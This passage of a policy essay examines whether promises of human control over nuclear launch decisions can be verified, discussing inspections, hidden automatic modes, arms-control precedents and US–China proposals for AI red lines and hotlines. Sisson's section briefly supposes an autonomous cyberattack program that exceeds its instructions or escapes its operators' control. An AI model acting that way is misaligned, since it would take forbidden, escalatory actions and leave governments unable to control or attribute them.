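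Reading a system's source code might not reveal a hidden function either. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it secretly adds a way to break into other programs. The source code of those programs would show nothing wrong.

The host could also change the software after the inspectors left. To detect this, inspectors could record the program's digital fingerprint and compare it on the next visit. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole program, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. But a dishonest host could make its own computer report the expected number. Inspectors would need to control the measuring equipment, and no military is likely to let a rival attach equipment to its launch network.

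Finally, the automatic mode might be dormant. The Soviet General Staff had to switch Perimeter on before it could operate, so an inspector watching the system on an ordinary day would have seen no activity.

Honest governments have good reasons to refuse such inspections. An opponent who knew how a launch center checks its orders might learn to forge an order or block a real one. In their earlier paper, Su and colleagues call the necessary level of access "practically impossible, even in cooperative regimes".

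### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose that foreign officials think there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden automatic mode. The state invites them to a drill in which two officers check an order and turn their keys. The officials can update their estimate with the same rule that applies to warning systems:

chance of a hidden mode after a clean result = (prior × chance that a cheater passes) ÷ (prior × chance that a cheater passes + (1 − prior) × chance that an honest state passes)

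A state with a hidden mode would pass the drill every time, because it would switch the mode off and let its officers turn the keys. An honest state would also pass every time. Passing the drill therefore leaves the officials' initial estimate of 10% unchanged, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%.

Suppose an inspection has a 30% chance of finding a hidden mode if one exists, and the inspectors find nothing. A cheater had a 70% chance of passing, so the estimated chance of cheating falls from 10% to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.9), or about 7%. The table gives the result for other starting estimates and better inspections.

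| Chance of a hidden mode before the inspection | After a clean inspection that would find it 30% of the time | 60% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |

A suspicious government still has a 9% doubt after even a very good inspection, and a government that already trusts the other side has little need for one.

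Repeating the inspection helps only if each visit has an independent chance of finding a hidden mode. In that case, seven clean visits would lower the 10% estimate to below 1%. But the chance of detection might be 30% because inspectors are allowed into only some of the buildings. If so, seven clean visits to those buildings would leave the estimate at 7%, because inspectors would never see a mode hidden elsewhere.

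Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest state. Military software contains test modes, emergency procedures and old functions that nobody has removed, and some of these might look like an automatic launch. Suppose one state in ten had a hidden automatic launch mode, and an inspection detected it 30% of the time but also raised a false alarm in 5% of honest states. An alarm would then mean only a 40% chance that the state had a hidden mode.

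A refusal to allow inspections is weak evidence of cheating for the same reason. If every cheater and nine in ten honest states would refuse, a refusal raises the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 10% to 11%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate. But the calculation shows that evidence is useful only if honest and dishonest states would produce it at different rates. A government that wants to reassure others has to find something that it can do easily but a cheater cannot.

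An inspection might also deter a government from building a hidden mode, since even a 30% risk of exposure could outweigh a small benefit.

### What earlier agreements made visible

The closest precedent for the Lima sentence is the agreement Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made in Moscow in January 1994 to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other by the end of May. Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similar promise in 1998. Neither agreement provided for inspections. A visitor to a silo would have seen no difference, because only the data stored in a guidance computer had changed.

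The pledge was also easy to reverse. Bruce Blair and two colleagues pointed out in 1997 that commanders on both sides could reload the old targets within seconds. They added that a Russian missile launched by accident without target data would automatically switch back to its wartime target, so the pledge did not protect against the accident it seemed designed for.

The detargeting pledge probably had some value as a political signal that the two countries no longer saw each other as enemies. A promise of human control is a little harder to break quickly and secretly, because a government that took the crews out of its launch centers would have to redesign equipment and retrain people, which takes years and leaves traces. But if engineers had already built a hidden automatic mode, switching it on could be as quick as retargeting a missile.

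Missile inspections revealed far more. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors chose a missile after they arrived, and their hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first to hide their design, but the number remained visible.

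This worked because the treaty limited objects that people could count, and a state could show the number without revealing much else. But counting warheads does not show who or what could order a launch. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether its two-sided model can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

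Checking the inside of a warhead is harder, and no arms control treaty has required it. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure the radiation from a closed container and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. This "information barrier" keeps the detailed measurements secret. More recent work on this problem takes place in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014. The partnership includes about 30 countries and the European Union, according to Su and colleagues.

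The idea only partly carries over to software. The equipment can look for plutonium because physicists know its radiation pattern in advance. An automatic launch mode has no known pattern, and a device that could reliably recognize such a mode would have to work out what any program does, which is the problem the device was supposed to solve.

Crisis hotlines let leaders explain an action while it is happening, though they cannot be used to verify anything in advance. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft sent to the area were going to help the ship. Soviet forces nearby could check this by watching where the aircraft went.

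A hotline is most useful when one side uses it to predict something the other side can soon see for itself, but telling the other side that "a human made this decision" gives it no such prediction to check.

### Six ways of getting evidence

Governments could still learn something about each other's arrangements without a treaty. The table compares six methods.

| Method | What it could reveal | Secrets at risk | How a state could cheat |
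|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing doctrine and safety rules | Who must act, and which office is responsible | Few, because the publisher chooses the text | Keep a different rule in a classified document |
| Exchanging definitions | Whether both governments mean the same thing | Almost none | Agree to a definition and ignore it |
| Demonstrations | That people can carry out a launch order by hand | How long each step takes | Switch off the automatic mode for the day |
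| Joint study of past false alarms | How officers check a doubtful warning | Weaknesses of sensors still in use | Supply edited records |
| Inspecting interfaces | Whether a launch needs a physical human action | Where an enemy could block or trigger a launch | Build a second route to the missile |
| Intelligence collection | Tests, purchases and what insiders say | The collector's sources | Test indoors or plant false information |

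Published rules are more informative than they look if many people have to follow them. Training thousands of officers on procedures a government does not intend to use is harder than publishing a misleading doctrine. The American rules on launch crews and the two-person requirement are examples, but China publishes much less.

The American example also shows the limit of the method, since the Trump administration's 2026 memorandum called for a classified annex and outsiders cannot tell whether the annex contains a rule on nuclear launch. The Future of Life Institute proposes regular, voluntary audits within each country of the AI used in nuclear command. Readers would learn more from a published audit summary than from the doctrine alone, because the auditors would have examined real systems, but foreign readers would still have to rely on the auditors' honesty.

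Exchanges on definitions have already begun outside government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to a transcript from Brookings (2025), the participants decided early on that the lack of shared definitions was limiting how precisely they understood each other. Each side therefore wrote a parallel list of terms, and the American list appears in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

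Su, Wan and colleagues report that "NC3" in China refers mainly to the software and applications in command-and-control systems, while in the United States it also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. A joint promise to keep people in charge of "NC3" might therefore cover an American radar station but not a Chinese one, without either government breaking the promise.

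Perry World House argues that because AI comes largely from private companies, some of its standards and tests are already public and therefore easier to cite in an agreement than classified programs. That seems right for warning classifiers and language models, where both governments could name the same test. Public tests help less with launch equipment, which has no commercial counterpart.

As the drill showed, demonstrations cannot give observers reason to think a hidden automated mode is less likely, but ending them might give observers reason to think it is more likely. If a government had invited observers to its drills for ten years and then stopped without explanation, they would have some reason to ask whether crews still did the job.

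If American and Chinese officials studied false alarms together, they would learn more about habits than about equipment. The Americans could explain how officers traced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 to a training tape and a faulty chip, then ask how a Chinese duty officer would respond to the same warnings. Because the cases are old, discussing them would reveal few current secrets. China has apparently never published an account of a comparable false alarm, so Chinese officials might learn more than they shared. The exchange could still benefit the United States, which would be safer if Chinese officers were better at spotting a false warning.

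Russia and the United States have gone beyond old records before. At the end of 1999, when governments feared that computers would misread the year 2000, Russian officers monitored missile warning data alongside Americans in Colorado. The two presidents agreed in 2000 to open a permanent joint center in Moscow, but it never opened. Su and colleagues still list joint data centers as a longer-term option for governments, along with exchanging the results of tests on advanced AI models.

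Interface inspection is the most promising of the six on technical grounds. Inspectors would examine the point where the command network connects to the missile and ignore the code. If the only electrical path to the missile ran through a switch that a person had to turn by hand, software could not complete the circuit by itself. Inspectors would then only need to check the wiring, which they can do much better than they can determine what a computer might do.

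A test device could work like an information barrier. It would send a dummy launch signal with the keys unturned and show a green light if nothing got through. Inspectors would learn that the switch worked without seeing the codes or circuits.

The method has two serious problems. First, inspectors must know every way to launch the missile, and even honest states have more than one. American officers aboard an aircraft can launch land-based missiles by radio if an attack has destroyed the underground launch centers. An inspector who found the radio receiver would have found a way around the underground crew's keys, although people in the aircraft would still turn keys. Second, the United States would have to explain this emergency system to a rival that might want to jam it.

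The result also holds only for the launcher inspected, on the day of the inspection. Inspectors could not check a submarine on patrol, and mobile launchers survive by staying hidden. A government would accept interface inspections only if it cared a great deal about reassuring its rival, and none currently does.

Intelligence agencies are the most likely source of evidence because they do not need the other country's permission to collect it. American officials tracked a 1984 test of the Soviet Perimeter system, and Soviet insiders gave interviews about it, but neither source established whether a person makes the final decision. Satellite photographs of a Chinese command post would therefore not settle the question for China either.

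An intelligence agency that found proof of a violation might be unable to use it. To convince other countries, its government would have to reveal how it knew, which could expose an agent or a tapped cable. The government would probably raise the matter in private or say nothing.

### The case against relying on agreements, and the reply

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) against relying on agreements of this kind. He writes that past treaties worked because each side could generally see the weapons, for example in satellite photographs of silos or submarines under construction. AI development, however, takes place out of view and mostly for civilian purposes. On-site inspections would help little, because inspectors could learn what a computer does only by viewing the code actually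 running on it, and a determined adversary could easily disguise that code's purpose. He concludes that any limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

Lin adds that a government joining such an agreement would give up potentially useful capabilities with no assurance that its rivals had done the same. He therefore advises governments to limit their own use of AI rather than depend on mutual restraint. He lists conditions that make a use less risky, including low stakes, time for people to review the output, a clear way to tell whether the output was right, and the ability to carry on if the AI fails. An AI system used to classify warnings during a missile attack would meet few of these conditions.

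The technical part of this argument is strong. Su and colleagues reach a similar view through different reasoning, noting that AI does not necessarily change a weapon's physical signature and that it may be even harder to determine how much AI influenced a decision. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and considers a complete ban on its military use unlikely, but leaves room for banning particular uses.

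But the conclusion fits some promises better than others. Lin's argument about agreements concerns AI that would help one country destroy another's nuclear forces, such as software that locates submarines. Verification matters for such software because a country that gave it up while its rival secretly kept it would be in danger.

A promise of human control is different, because a country with missile submarines at sea can make it without verification and lose almost nothing by keeping it if the other side cheats. Suppose the United States learned that China had secretly automated its launch decision. The United States would be less safe, because a Chinese malfunction could now start a war. But automating its own launch decision would not reduce that danger, and would add the risk of an American malfunction. With its submarines at sea, the United States would do better to keep people in charge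 whatever China did.

Verification would still have practical value. In a crisis, an American President who knew about the Chinese system would avoid anything that might set it off, such as cutting communications with Beijing. If he wrongly believed that people were in charge, he might take that risk.

The argument is also weaker for a country that might want an automatic launch. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, discusses in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not. Keeping the promise would be a real sacrifice for such a country, so others would have more reason to doubt it.

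Secret cheating is less likely because a government that hid an automatic system would lose the system's main benefit, which is deterrence. This is not decisive, though, since the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

An unverified promise can still be useful. It gives an engineer or a lawyer inside the government a reason to object to a design, and a government that made the promise publicly would be more embarrassed if an insider revealed a breach. It also gives foreign diplomats agreed wording to ask about. Negotiating the promise may also put the subject on the agenda. Vaddi recalls that people working on nuclear policy asked why they needed to talk about AI at all when they had so many other problems.

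The history of unverified promises supports both sides. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that his country would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from the field. Neither agreed to inspections. Both countries pulled back thousands of weapons, although American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its withdrawal. Both governments had a strong interest in doing so anyway, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and neither wanted to lose track of Soviet weapons.

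The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a promise without inspections can fail. Like the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. Western governments learned the scale of the program largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Soviet leaders had thought the weapons were worth having and that the other side could not detect them.

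The United States gains nothing by breaking the Lima promise, so its case looks more like the 1991 announcements. The promise is closer to the biological weapons case for any government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. China is probably somewhere between the two, and it may be moving toward the biological weapons case if it is building forces that must launch quickly to survive.

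An unverified norm does harm if a government relies on it. If American planners assumed that Chinese officers would always catch a false alarm, and therefore allowed a risky exercise near Chinese radars, they would be worse off than with no promise. Lin does not reject norms either, and ends by welcoming the movement toward common commitments on responsible military AI and the unofficial talks among the nuclear powers. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much to rely on norms.

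### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

The most specific recent proposals come from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, both participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. They published an American and a Chinese view together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Reuters reported on the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, which The Straits Times carried.

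Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the target country might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Tsinghua publication, had likewise called it critical for the two countries to define and recognize each other's red lines. Xiao also welcomed Sisson's earlier suggestion that they rank the risks together.

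Jiang's nuclear red line would largely repeat the Lima sentence but add protection for command systems. That protection would be slightly easier to check, because a country has some chance of noticing an attack on its own network but cannot see whether its rival has an automatic launch mode.

Detecting a cyberattack would still not show whether a person had ordered it. The rule that both experts propose allows a cyberattack on nuclear command if a human starts it, so a government accused of breaking the rule could say that an officer had given the order. A complete ban on such attacks would be easier to monitor because any attack would be a violation. Neither military is likely to accept a complete ban, since disrupting the other side's command is an obvious aim in a major war.

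Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Lin considers the phrase useful even without a strict definition because "meaningful" directs attention to what the person is supposed to do. A definition requiring that the person have enough time, information from more than one source and the authority to refuse would go well beyond the Lima statement. It would remove the excuse that each side had understood the promise differently, though it would not make cheating harder.

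His third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could say that the operation was an accident, that nobody had authorized it, or that officials were still investigating.

The 1967 precedent suggests that a message calling an attack accidental would be believable if the attack then stopped. It would be much less believable if the sender could not stop the attack, which is a real possibility with a program that had escaped its operators' control.

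The first difficulty may be getting China to answer a call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military line between the two countries, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She attributes this to a system in which junior officers cannot act until the leadership has agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer", but Jiang's scenario allows only minutes.

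Advance notices avoid this problem because nobody has to decide anything during a crisis. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* lists notifications of missile launches and major exercises among the existing measures that governments could adapt for AI. It supports considering a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, but argues that confidence-building measures, modest steps that make each side's behavior more predictable, can go ahead while a treaty is negotiated. For example, a government could announce a large test of automated cyber defenses in advance.

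Such notices have to reach radar crews. Norway had told Russia about its research rocket before the 1995 alert, but the information did not reach the Russian crews.

Neither government has endorsed the proposals. China has an office that could handle them, since one department of its Foreign Ministry covers AI, nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the subject is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. After the September summit, the two countries announced a channel for AI incidents. It could become the line Jiang wants, but they have not said publicly whether their militaries will use it.
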